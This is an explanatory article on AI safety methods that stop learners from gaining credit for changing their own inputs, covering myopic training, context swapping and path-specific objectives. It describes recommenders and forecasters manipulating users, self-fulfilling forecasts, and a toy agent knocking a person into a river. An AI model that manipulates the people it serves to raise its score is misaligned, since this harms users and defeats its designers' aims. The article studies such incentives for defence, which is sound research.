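# Severing AI agents from the consequences of their own actions as a safety technique

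## How a learner comes to profit from changing its own inputs

Many machine-learning systems change the data they later learn from. The usual example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts which articles a user will click. It can raise its score by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable, for instance by showing them one kind of story until they click on little else, or by driving off readers whose tastes are hard to guess. The designers would consider the second method cheating, but a count of correct predictions does not distinguish it from the first. Researchers in AI safety have proposed several training methods that leave such a system free to affect its users while giving it no credit for doing so. Severing is a general name for these methods, which arrange training so that no reward or loss caused by an output's effect on later inputs feeds back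 into the learner.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named the underlying phenomenon in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learner's outputs cause in its own input data. In the recommender it takes two forms: the mix of users changes as some stay and others leave, and each user's tastes change with what that user reads. Shifts can also have causes outside the learner. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of an ageing population, which changes a hospital's patients whether or not the hospital runs a predictive model.

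Auto-induced shifts are often harmless, and some are intended. A good collision warning makes drivers brake, which prevents the predicted crash. The recommender's case is worse because the shift raises the score while undermining the purpose behind it. The designers can't easily write that purpose into the score, since they would have to put a value on every set of tastes a reader might end up with. Learning that value from human feedback has the same problem, because a system can also improve its feedback by changing the humans who give it.

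Krueger and colleagues therefore study incentives, and they distinguish whether an incentive is present, revealed or pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the score. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance; otherwise it is *hidden*. It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. In the recommender, an incentive to drive people away is present if some types of user are easier to predict than others. It stays hidden from a learning algorithm whose updates don't depend on who comes back the next day. A learner may fail to pursue even a revealed incentive, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which articles repel which users.

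Machine learning already relies on keeping some incentives hidden from the learner. A model would score better if it memorised the test set, so engineers keep the test set out of training. Memorising it would still raise the score, but the model has no way to do so. A change to the training procedure can therefore reveal a hidden incentive even if the scoring stays the same. Good behaviour from a weak learner is also poor evidence that the incentive is hidden, since the learner may not have found how to exploit it yet.

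### Three routes by which credit reaches an action

The most direct route is the one that reinforcement learning builds in on purpose. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy, a rule for choosing actions, so as to maximise present and future rewards together:

$$r_i + \gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In an invented example, a sober article earns 0.50 expected clicks today and an inflammatory one earns 0.45, but the inflammatory one also raises expected clicks by 0.02 on every later visit. That later gain is worth $0.02\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it comes to 0.18, more than the 0.05 lost today, so training pushes the policy towards the inflammatory article. The gain equals the loss when $\gamma$ is about 0.71. At $\gamma = 0$ the later gain has no weight, so training favours the sober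 article.

In myopic optimisation, the discount factor is set to zero, so each action earns credit only for its immediate reward. The resulting policy need not behave myopically. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that language models are trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and still produce coherent paragraphs. A myopically trained policy can likewise carry out long, coherent sequences of actions.

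Myopia looks like a brute-force cure for the whole problem. It isn't, because credit has other ways in.

A learner can come to profit from changing its own inputs through repeated updating on data that it has already influenced. Research on "performative prediction", which Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) survey in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, treats this as a cycle in which engineers fit a model, its deployment shifts the data, and they fit it again. Fybish and Susnjak describe a case in which a model predicts that a patient will probably die, clinicians withdraw life-saving treatment partly on that basis, and the patient dies. The next training set then contains a death that matches the prediction, so the pattern behind it looks better supported, although no step in the cycle involves planning ahead.

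A learner can also credit an action with the effects of earlier actions merely because the two are correlated. For example, a recommender might show one reader outrage for weeks and so give the reader a taste for it. The logs would then record high click rates for outrage, and an algorithm that averages the immediate reward for each type of article would credit today's article with an effect that last week's articles produced. Krueger and colleagues found this in a simple learner whose discount factor was zero. Its current action usually matched its previous one, so in some runs it kept choosing an action that increased reward only on the following step.

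The remaining route is an outer loop, meaning any process that selects among learners or settings by their results over a longer period. Population-based training, for example, trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly perturbs their training settings. Each learner may be perfectly myopic, but one that happens to have made its users more predictable during the interval scores well and gets copied, and the copies keep doing what it did. Krueger and colleagues saw users' interests drift further under this kind of selection in a simulated news service. An engineer also runs an outer loop, by hand, when comparing saved versions of a recommender after a month of live use and keeping the most accurate one.

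### Reading incentives off a diagram

With several routes in play it helps to have a way of checking for them. A causal influence diagram is a graph of decisions, chance variables and rewards in which arrows show what affects what. The recommender needs only three nodes:

```
posts ───────────────► clicks
  │                      ▲
  └──► user's opinion ───┘
```

The system chooses the posts, the user's opinion is a chance variable, and clicks are the reward. Posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by changing what interests them.

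An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it could score higher by steering that variable. The formal version, from Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, isolates one channel. Take an optimal policy, and ask what the expected reward would be if some other decision $d$ affected the variable $X$ while everything else went on as before. There is a control incentive on $X$ in a given situation if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, this changes the expected reward:

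$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U]$$

Here $U$ is the reward, $U_{X_d}$ is the reward when $d$ acts only through $X$, and both expectations are conditional on what the agent observes. Everitt and colleagues proved that, for a single decision, a control incentive over $X$ is possible if and only if a directed path runs from the action through $X$ to the reward, which one can check by looking at the graph. "Possible" means that some choice of numbers for the graph produces the incentive.

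In the small graph, the user's opinion is on such a path, so the recommender can have an incentive to steer it. The opinion the user held before first opening the site would not be on one, because no arrow leads to it from the posts, even though changing it might greatly increase the reward.

The same paper proposes rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, instead of for real clicks. This removes the arrow from opinion to reward, and with it the control incentive. The repair depends on the model accurately describing the original user. If its training data come from people whom earlier posts had already changed, that influence still affects the reward.

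Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not measure how strong an incentive is, and that if the diagram omits an arrow, the test can pass a system it should have flagged. It is also unclear whether the test applies to deployed systems, which often receive no reward because their parameters no longer change. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the training diagram still predicts how such a system behaves. This rests on the substantive assumption that training produces a system that acts as if it were optimising its training reward.

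### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A pure forecaster seems safer than a recommender, since all it does is state probabilities. Whether it is depends on how its designers score it. They would normally choose a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true belief, provided the report does not affect the outcome. Squared error, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, is the standard example. If an event has probability $q$ and the forecaster reports $p$, the expected squared error is

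$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term on the right is smallest when the report is honest, at $p = q$. The second measures how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster cannot change it so long as the report has no influence on the event.

If the forecast can affect the event, let $f(p)$ be the probability of the event once people have heard the forecast $p$. The expected error becomes $(p-f(p))^2 + f(p)(1-f(p))$. The forecaster can now influence the second term, which shrinks when the forecast pushes the event towards certainty. This is the same incentive the recommender had. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that proper scoring rules can reward this kind of manipulation.

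A forecast that is still correct after its announcement, so that $f(p) = p$, is called a fixed point, or more familiarly a self-fulfilling prophecy. There can be several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run, whose readers decide on that basis whether to withdraw their money. With the response curve they chose, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all come true in the sense that the announced probability is then the real one. Squared error does not treat them alike. The expected loss is 0.09 at 10% and at 90% but 0.24 at 60%, so the rule favours either extreme over the middle and has no preference at all between a bank that is probably safe and one that probably collapses. (The best-scoring report overall, called the performative optimum, is a flat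 100%, with a loss of 0.054 and a true probability of 94.6%.)

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) traces this worry to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in a 1928 thesis that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible. A public forecast can still be accurate if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches the outcome that follows its publication. But accuracy is not enough, since a forecast of collapse can be accurate because it caused the collapse.

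### Severing credit and limiting influence

A system with no incentive to change its users can still change them. Severing removes the arrow from opinion to reward in the small graph, but preventing influence would require removing the arrow from posts to opinion, which is impossible for any recommender that people read.

Penalising influence makes the reward depend on how far opinion has moved. This adds an arrow from opinion to reward, which makes a control incentive possible by the path criterion. The system now scores higher by holding opinion in place. Rewarding a system when the world stays as it was has much the same effect. Krueger and colleagues object that people's preferences ought to be able to change, for example in response to good arguments or evidence. A recommender rewarded for keeping preferences fixed would have an incentive to hide good arguments. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt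 (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, likewise distinguish removing a control incentive from trying not to influence something and from trying to keep it constant. They warn that a system with no incentive over its users' preferences may still shift them systematically as a side effect. In their simulation, some drift occurred even when the recommendations were random.

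A system severed from the consequences of its actions can still predict them. *AI Safety* (2026) describes Scientist AI, a proposed predictor that can forecast how an action would change the world, even though causing that change does not help it meet its training objective. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) therefore allows questions about downstream consequences but rules out training signals that depend on them.

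A recent experiment with human subjects gives some idea of how much influence can survive without any credit. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, had 201 people play a game with two boxes. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the player would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that the player would take both. In each of five rounds, players chose before learning the prediction and then saw the result. There was no real predictor. The "AI" always predicted one box for 100 of the players and two boxes for the other 101. The overall accuracy of these predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds, although the prediction policy never changed.

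Nearly all of the rise in accuracy came from the group for whom the AI always predicted two boxes. Box B was always empty in that group, so anyone who took it alone earned nothing that round, which gave people an ordinary financial reason to start taking both. By the last round, only 30.6% of them still took one box. Behaviour in the other group stayed flat. The study also had no arm in which a random device filled the boxes, so it cannot separate the influence of a supposed AI prediction from ordinary learning about payoffs. This makes it weak evidence for the authority of AI. But whichever explanation is right, a predictor that learned nothing and received no credit became more accurate because its outputs changed the behaviour of the people it was predicting, and no severing method would have stopped that.

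Severing could have made a difference if an engineer had then tested both constant policies and kept the more accurate one. In the first round, the two were about equally accurate. By the fifth, "always two boxes" was right about 69% of the time and "always one box" about half the time. The engineer would therefore have kept "always two boxes", which left every player with $1 or nothing, and dropped "always one box", which paid $3 or $4. That selection is an outer loop, and it would have rewarded a policy for making its own predictions come true.

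Any method that claims to sever credit can be put to the same four questions:

1. Which link does it cut? It might remove an arrow from the diagram, set a discount factor to zero, or change what the outer loop gets to see.
2. Under what assumptions does the cut hold?
3. How does it break, and in particular, can credit get round it by one of the other routes?
4. What does it cost in capability? Some of the long-range effects that a severed learner gets no credit for are ones its designers would have wanted.

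## Shuffling learners between environments

If a recommender makes its readers more predictable and is moved to different readers the next day, another recommender gets the benefit. Context swapping applies this idea in training by moving learners between environments. *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, a 2019 workshop paper by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, presented a remedy for the incentive to cause such changes, along with a small environment for detecting it. Krueger and colleagues described the method in full the following year.

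The method trains N learners in parallel in N copies of the same environment, or in N similar ones. At each time-step, every learner makes an observation, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to the next copy in a fixed order. With four learners, A to D, the rotation looks like this:

| Step | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | D | A | B | C |
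| 3 | C | D | A | B |
| 4 | B | C | D | A |

Whatever A does to copy 1 at the first step affects D, then C, then B. The action still affects the later state of its environment, and that state still affects a reward, but a different learner receives the reward.

The number of learners, N, must be larger than T, the number of training steps between two rounds of selection in the outer loop, so that no learner acts in the same copy of the environment twice within one interval. After N steps, a learner returns to a copy that it changed earlier, so Farquhar and colleagues say that swapping weakens the control incentive without removing it.

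### Two tests for a hidden incentive

Krueger and colleagues wanted to rule out weakness as the reason for a learner's good behaviour, so they built two environments so simple that any learner to which the incentive is revealed should pursue it. They call these environments unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on pieces of code.

The first is for reinforcement learning and adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting although both would do better if both cooperated. Here the learner's opponent is its own previous move. The reward at each step depends on what it did last time and what it does now:

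| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting gives 1/2 more reward than cooperating in each row, but having cooperated at the previous step adds 1 compared with having defected in each column. Cooperating therefore loses 1/2 now and gains 1 at the next step, which is worthwhile if the discount factor is above 1/2 but never if it is zero. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −1/2.

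A myopic learner should defect every time, so cooperation counts as failure in this test. Cooperation stands for any action that sacrifices reward now to put the environment into a state that yields more reward later, such as showing readers articles they don't much like because the articles will make them easier to predict.

The learner can't observe its previous move, and its policy is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes an action more likely the more reward follows it, and set the discount factor to zero.

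The second test is for supervised learning, where a model learns to predict given targets. At each step the learner receives no input and predicts two random numbers, both with mean zero. Its loss is the squared error. The second number always has variance 1, while the first has variance $\sigma^2$ or 0, depending on a hidden state. If the learner's prediction for the second number is above 0.5, the hidden state makes the first number's variance 0 at the next step.

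The best predictions for the current step are both zero. Raising the second prediction to just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error, but it makes the first number perfectly predictable at the next step, which reduces the expected squared error there by $\sigma^2$. If $\sigma^2$ is larger than 0.25, a forecaster does better over time by making a forecast it has no reason to believe. A learner fails to the extent that its second prediction exceeds 0.5.

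### How selection reveals the incentive

Plain learners almost always passed both tests. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training to tune the learning rate, large populations often failed, even though the rewards, the losses and the myopic learners inside the loop were unchanged. Failures became more common with shorter intervals between selection steps and with larger populations. Shorter intervals allow more rounds of selection, and a larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner to copy.

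Surprisingly, short intervals made things worse. Population-based training ranked the learners only by their reward on the last step of each interval, and cooperation appeared even when the interval was a single step. This is evidence against the obvious explanation for the failures, that the outer loop judges results over a longer period than the learner does.

A little algebra explains it. Suppose a learner cooperates with a steady probability $c$. Then it probably also cooperated last time with probability $c$, and its expected reward on any one step is

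$$c - \tfrac{1}{2}c - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}(c - 1),$$

which rises with $c$. A single reward therefore carries information about the learner's past behaviour, and selecting on it favours cooperators. With context swapping, the previous move in the environment belongs to some other learner, who cooperates with probability $m$. The expected reward becomes

$$m - \tfrac{1}{2}c - \tfrac{1}{2},$$

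which falls as $c$ rises. The learner pays for its own cooperation and collects the proceeds of someone else's.

To illustrate the case without swapping, Krueger and colleagues start with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. The interval is 1, and at each step the best learner replaces the worst. One learner switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so selection replaces a neighbour with a copy of it. At the next step the original defector earns −1/2 as a consequence of its own defection, while the copy earns 1/2. If the same rules continue, both defectors soon earn −1/2, less than the three cooperators' 0. Selection then replaces the defectors one after the other, and within a few steps all five learners cooperate again.

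When the same five learners rotate between environments, the defector usually follows a cooperator into each one and earns 1/2, the highest reward in the table. The learner that comes after the defector is still cooperating and earns −1, the lowest. Selection therefore replaces that learner with a copy of the defector. The same then happens to the learner behind the new defector, and defection spreads until all five defect, which is the desired result in this test.

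The experiments broadly agreed with this. In both tests, swapping made learners behave much like those with no outer loop. The exception was a population of 10 with an interval of 1, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Krueger and colleagues do not explain this, but it may be due to chance. Under swapping, the move a learner inherits changes its reward by 1, while its own move changes it by only 1/2. With ten learners and a round of copying after every step, a cooperator that inherited a few good environments by luck could spread before its disadvantage showed.

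### Longer horizons and misleading correlations

Krueger and colleagues suspected that population-based training reveals the incentive both by optimising over a longer period and by picking up the correlation between a learner's current policy and the state its past actions produced. They tested each property using an algorithm that has it but not the other.

To isolate the effect of the longer period, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that also used REINFORCE and maximised the sum of rewards over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1, as expected if the longer period is what matters. The problem therefore isn't peculiar to evolutionary selection, since an outer loop that can add up rewards across steps is enough to cause it.

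The correlation arose without an outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. In this experiment the discount factor was zero, each estimate was an average of the immediate rewards so far, and the learner acted at random 10% of the time. The learner would defect if both previous moves were equally common, because the estimates would come to 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating. But the previous moves aren't equally common. During a run of cooperation the learner mostly records a 0 for cooperating, and during a run of defection it mostly records −1/2 for defecting. Averaging over such runs can make the two actions look equally good.

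In three of the first five runs that Krueger and colleagues show, the learner kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. In a larger set, 10 of 30 runs failed. In the failed runs, the learner's estimates for defecting and cooperating both stayed around −0.07, whereas in the runs that passed they were about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. The failure still occurred in runs of 50,000 steps instead of 3,000. When learners were swapped between environments, none came to cooperate most of the time, because the previous move in an environment was no longer the learner's own.

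The failure depended on the learner's starting conditions, however. Krueger and colleagues gave the learner an artificial memory of having defected twice in a row for −1/2 and started it in the state that follows cooperation. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. The result therefore refutes the claim that a discount factor of zero guarantees myopic behaviour, but it doesn't show that Q-learning commonly behaves non-myopically under that setting.

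A theorem about a related problem helps explain why the two estimates stay close to each other. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, considers environments whose rewards depend on the learner's policy as well as its action. One example is Newcomb's problem, which has the same structure as the two-box game in Naito and Shirado's experiment. In the paper's version, taking one box earns 10 if the predictor expected it and 0 if not, and taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, whatever the prediction. These rewards equal those in the prisoner's dilemma table multiplied by ten and then increased by ten, with cooperation in place of taking one box and the previous move in place of the prediction.

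Bell and colleagues proved that a learner of this type can settle only on a policy whose every action is the best one available given that policy. The proof assumes that the learner's estimates of each action's value become accurate and that it eventually almost always takes the action with the highest estimate. In Newcomb's problem, if the learner keeps trying both actions, the only such policy is to take both boxes, which corresponds to always defecting. The theorem does not strictly cover the learner that Krueger and colleagues trained, because that learner kept acting at random 10% of the time. But the same reasoning applies, because under any fixed policy defecting yields 1/2 more reward than cooperating, and the estimates would eventually reflect this.

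A Q-learner that mostly cooperates hasn't converged on cooperating. During a run of cooperation, an occasional defection yields a reward of 1/2 and raises the learner's estimate of the value of defecting, until the learner switches to defecting. Repeated defection then yields a reward of −1/2, so the estimate falls and the learner switches back. This offers a designer little reassurance, because a learner can exploit an incentive most of the time without ever converging on doing so.

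REINFORCE avoids the trap. Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* raises the possibility that an unexpectedly good starting position might strengthen whatever policy led the learner there. In this test, however, the extra point from past cooperation arrives whichever action the learner takes next, so on average it favours neither action. REINFORCE also uses each reward for one update and then discards it, so it doesn't carry forward averages from earlier policies.

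Carlsmith uses these tests to distinguish two kinds of episode. The intuitive episode is the natural unit that engineers often call an episode, such as one game of chess or one conversation with a user. The incentivised episode is the period over which training actively penalises a model for failing to optimise. Engineers often assume that training gives a model no reason to care about anything after the intuitive episode, but in the prisoner's dilemma test, where that episode is one step, population-based training makes the incentivised episode longer. Reading the training code should in principle reveal most such differences, but Carlsmith thinks experiments are needed too, and the Q-learning result is a good argument for them.

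### The recommender simulation

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news service to see whether algorithms that fail the unit tests cause trouble in a more realistic setting. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a loyalty, which determines how often those users visit, and a set of interests, which determines what they click on.

At each step, one user visits. The recommender, a small neural network, receives the user's type and chooses the top article, and the user then clicks on an article. The loyalty of users of that type then shifts in proportion to their interest in the top article, so badly served users come to make up a smaller share of the audience. Interest in the top article's topic also rises slightly among users of the visitor's type, and the simulation rescales their interests to keep the overall amount fixed. This second change imitates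 the illusory truth effect, in which people find a claim more believable if they have seen it before.

The rules of this simulation ensure that any recommender changes its users, so Krueger and colleagues tested whether selection through population-based training makes the change larger. They trained 20 recommenders at a time, with and without this selection, and repeated this 20 times. In the runs with selection, copies of the most accurate recommenders replaced the least accurate every 10 steps.

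Selection made the recommenders more accurate, and they became accurate sooner. It also made the audience and its interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. The audience typically collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

Faster learning alone could produce faster drift, so it is more informative to compare recommenders of equal accuracy. Those trained with selection had shifted their users less than the others had when accuracy was below 60%, but more when it was above 60%. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong recommenders can take advantage of the incentive that selection reveals. The pattern appeared only when the audience started out roughly evenly mixed and loyalty changed faster than interests. The researchers describe the simulation as an extremely crude picture of reality, and it is better evidence that the effect can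 occur than of how large it would be on a real site.

Context swapping did not work here. Combined with population-based training, it made no significant difference to how fast or how far the users changed. Without population-based training, it mainly hampered learning. The rotation was long enough, with 20 learners and an interval of 10, so the failure must have had another cause.

Krueger and colleagues blame the divergence of the copies. All 20 simulated audiences start identical, but each develops according to what its visitors have seen. The same type of user may come to prefer sport in one copy and politics in another. The recommender receives only the user's type, so it cannot distinguish the copies, and no single prediction can be right for both. This problem never arises in the prisoner's dilemma, because each environment has only two possible states and defecting is the better immediate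 choice in both.

Few studies have tested the method since. Farquhar and colleagues reran the recommender simulation in 2022 and found that swapping slowed the drift in preferences at first but increased it later.

### Swapping in a single world

The method depends on the copies of the environment being independent, so that what a learner does in one has no effect on the others. The copies must also remain interchangeable, so that the same behaviour is good in all of them. The unit tests are built so that both conditions hold. In the recommender simulation, the copies are independent but stop being interchangeable as it runs, because of the shifts that swapping is meant to discourage.

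A deployed system has only one world, so the nearest equivalent to copies of its environment would be separate groups of users, with a different model serving each group in turn. If a news site updated its recommenders daily and kept the most accurate ones once a month, the interval of 30 steps would require at least 31 recommenders and 31 groups of readers. The groups would have to start alike and stay alike, despite their different histories. They would also have to avoid influencing one another, even though readers share links and talk. If a recommender changed the national conversation, the change would spread to other groups, and the recommender would encounter its own effects in the next group it served.

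Some systems have an environment that can't be divided. For example, the newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run has only one bank to forecast. If its forecast changes how depositors behave next week, every forecaster in the rotation faces that changed behavior, including the one that caused it.

The 31 recommenders must also be different learners. Companies usually serve all their users with the same model, and rotating identical copies of it would do nothing against an outer loop, because the next occupant of each environment would have the same policy as the last. In that case $m$ equals $c$, and the formula for the swapped reward reduces to the original one.

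Swapping learners also fails to prevent selection for cooperation if the outer loop compares whole populations. It changes which learner receives the benefit of cooperation but not the total, so a population of cooperators still averages 0 per step and a population of defectors −1/2. An engineer who tries two training set-ups, each with its own rotating population, and keeps the one with the higher average reward would be selecting for cooperation again. Carlsmith mentions researchers' choices among algorithms as an outer loop of this kind, and considers the pressure generally weak enough to ignore next to that of gradient descent. That seems reasonable for a handful of informal comparisons, but less so for an automated search over thousands of set-ups, which is much closer to population-based training.

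The reward table shows the most visible loss in capability. A population that passes the test earns 1/2 less per step than one that fails, even when the investment would have been a good one. A recommender that introduced readers to a demanding subject they later came to enjoy would get no credit for it under rotation, because the method does not distinguish between good and bad ways of changing an audience. The method also requires training N learners where one might have been enough, and Krueger and colleagues observed slower learning when the copies differ.

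Adding more learners would not solve the problem of divergence. A longer rotation delays each learner's return to an environment it has changed, but it also makes every learner cope with more histories. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the problem to the copies matching only at the start. The copies would need to match again at each new decision, so that a learner's reward came from a world identical to the present one except for the influence it is not supposed to exploit. Nobody can reset a real audience this way, so a designer who wants such a world has to calculate what it would have been like.

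## Leaving chosen causal paths out of the objective

Path-specific objectives replace context swapping's extra copies of the environment with a calculation. A recommender trained this way is scored on the clicks it would have received if its readers' tastes had developed as they would under some default behaviour, such as picking articles at random. The recommender may still change those tastes, but the change has no effect on its score. Farquhar and colleagues proposed the method in 2022 for any environment that contains what they call delicate state.

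A part of the world is delicate if it is both subtle, meaning hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning easy to harm by deliberate action. A reader's political beliefs are an example. Designers may have no acceptable way to rank the beliefs a reader could hold, or they may not trust their own ranking. Sometimes they could write the reward but not enforce it, because an agent that has rewritten its reward function can escape the penalty for doing so. The reward might also be illegal, as when a trading agent is rewarded for profits it makes by moving a market price. In all these cases, leaving the delicate part out of the reward function does not help if that part still affects something the reward depends on, as a reader's tastes affect clicks.

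Removing the incentive to steer something protects it only if it is also *stable*, meaning that unmotivated side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right spots but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. Similarly, a program that makes users type out a command before it deletes their files prevents slips but doesn't stop an intruder. Farquhar and colleagues hypothesize that political beliefs may be stable, since most people already think for themselves under influences from many directions.

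### The return in a world that did not happen

The method splits the state of the environment into a robust part, which the agent may steer, and a delicate part, $\mathbf{Z}$. Ordinary reinforcement learning judges an action $a$ by the expected return $\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}_{\pi,a}]$, where $\pi$ is the policy that the agent expects to follow afterwards. A path-specific objective judges it by

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}\right],$$

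where $\bar a$ is a default action and $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ is the course that the delicate state would have taken after $\bar a$. Everything else develops as it would after $a$.

In the causal influence diagram, this deletes the arrows into the delicate state from the action and the robust state. No path then runs from the action through the delicate state to the reward, so the agent has no control incentive over that state. The arrow from the delicate state to the reward remains, so the best action still depends on what readers like.

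The earlier example of two articles shows how this differs from myopia. The inflammatory article lost 0.05 clicks today and gained 0.02 on every later visit. If that gain comes from changed tastes, a path-specific objective excludes it at any discount factor, and the sober article scores higher. If the sober article also made readers more likely to renew their subscriptions, the objective would include that later benefit in full, whereas a myopic learner would get no credit for it.

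Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, had already formalised a one-step version, an idea of the AI researcher Chris Olah's. Taylor's formula draws two actions independently. The first, $A$, comes from the agent's actual distribution over actions, $d$, and determines the channel $B$. The second, $A'$, comes from a candidate distribution $d'$ and determines the outcome $C$ together with $B$:

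$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}\left[U(C)\right], \quad B \sim P(B \mid do(A)), \quad C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B)).$$

The distribution $d$ is optimal if no candidate does better against the channel that $d$ produces. A commenter on Taylor's post gave a simple case in which an agent outputs 0 or 1, an opponent copies it, and the agent earns 1 only if the two outputs differ. The agent always earns 0, but under the formula choosing at random is optimal and worth 0.5, because the opponent's output is drawn separately from the agent's. The return that such an agent maximises can therefore differ from the return it receives.

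Farquhar and colleagues extended the idea to many steps and described three ways to estimate how the delicate state would have evolved. The last column gives the version they used in the recommender simulation.

| Estimate | Source of the delicate state's values | When it is suitable | In the recommender simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | A simulation of a trusted default policy | The designer can simulate the whole system | Tastes as they would be after random recommendations |
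| State baseline | A rule for how the state usually evolves | The designer knows its natural tendency | Each user's favourite topic gains slightly at every step |
| Fixed state | A recorded value, held constant | The state changes little | Tastes stay as they were at the start |

The policy baseline is the most principled of the three, and the other two approximate it. No estimate may depend on anything downstream of the action, because that would restore the incentive.

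The choice of estimate also affects what the agent can respond to. In another example from the comments on Taylor's post, a coin toss decides whether someone will press a button. The agent sees the coin and then makes either a paperclip, which has value only if the button is pressed, or a staple, which has value only if it isn't. Under Taylor's formula, the agent ignores the coin and always makes whichever object is worth more. A policy baseline can avoid this mistake because it forecasts the delicate state from the current situation, including the coin, while a fixed state can't because it leaves out changes that would happen anyway.

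Everitt and colleagues proposed predicting clicks with a model of users' original tastes. Frozen preference models like this one are fixed-state estimates. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of that work, suggested keeping the effects of changed opinions out of the model by either treating posts as independent of one another or training only on users who had each seen a single post.

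Both suggestions have drawbacks. Koen Holtman, a researcher who works on similar designs, objected in an online comment that posts aren't independent in practice and that one post per user leaves little data to train on. If designers use ordinary click logs instead, the problem returns in another form. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that the clicks predicted from such logs depend on how people react to recommended content. A recommender trained on those predictions would adapt if people became easier to influence in some new way, and on one plausible reading that makes its influence on them goal-directed.

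### An ice cream and a person in the way

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method in an environment small enough to work out by hand. An agent has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A person blocks the short path, and the agent can knock them into a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, and the episode ends | Reward 1, and the episode ends |
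| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the episode ends |
| Barge | The person falls in; reward 0 | Nothing happens |

A standard agent barges, takes the short way and earns 10. A path-specific agent with a fixed-state estimate computes its return as if the person were still on the path, no matter what the agent does. By that calculation, barging and then taking the short way earns nothing, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1.

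If the person has already fallen into the river by accident, the river is their recorded position, so the short way is worth 10 and the agent takes it. The agent gets no credit for changing the person's position, but it can still respond to it. Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent with a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. It occasionally barged by mistake and then used the open path, which raised its average return to 1.43.

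A second return, used to judge the results, includes a penalty of 11 for barging. By this measure, the standard agent scores −1, the path-specific agent 1 and its error-prone version 0.9. An error-prone agent that never used the short path would do worse, since its accidents would incur the penalty and bring no benefit. The method is meant for cases where designers don't know what the penalty should be. In this environment, they could have put it into the reward.

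An outer selection loop could undo the cut. In the example, an engineer who compared the two agents by the reward they actually collected would keep the one that scored 10. To avoid this, the engineer has to use the substituted return for selection as well as training.

### Running the recommender simulation again

Farquhar and colleagues did this when they reran Krueger and colleagues' news simulation with population-based training. They treated tastes as delicate and loyalty as robust, reasoning that a service may fairly win loyalty by being good. Every ten steps, the selection procedure scored each recommender as if its users' tastes had followed one of the three estimates in the table above.

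Over 100 random seeds, tastes drifted more slowly under all three versions than under ordinary selection, and had moved less by the end of training. The policy baseline did marginally better than the other two. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and the calculation added less than 15% to training time.

The rerun also helps explain why context swapping slowed the drift at first and increased it later. An accurate recommender keeps showing users the same topics, which moves their tastes faster whatever its incentives. Early on, changing environments at every step slowed learning, so the recommenders were less accurate and changed their users less. Later, swapping acted as a regulariser, making the recommenders more accurate by keeping them from fitting the peculiarities of one audience.

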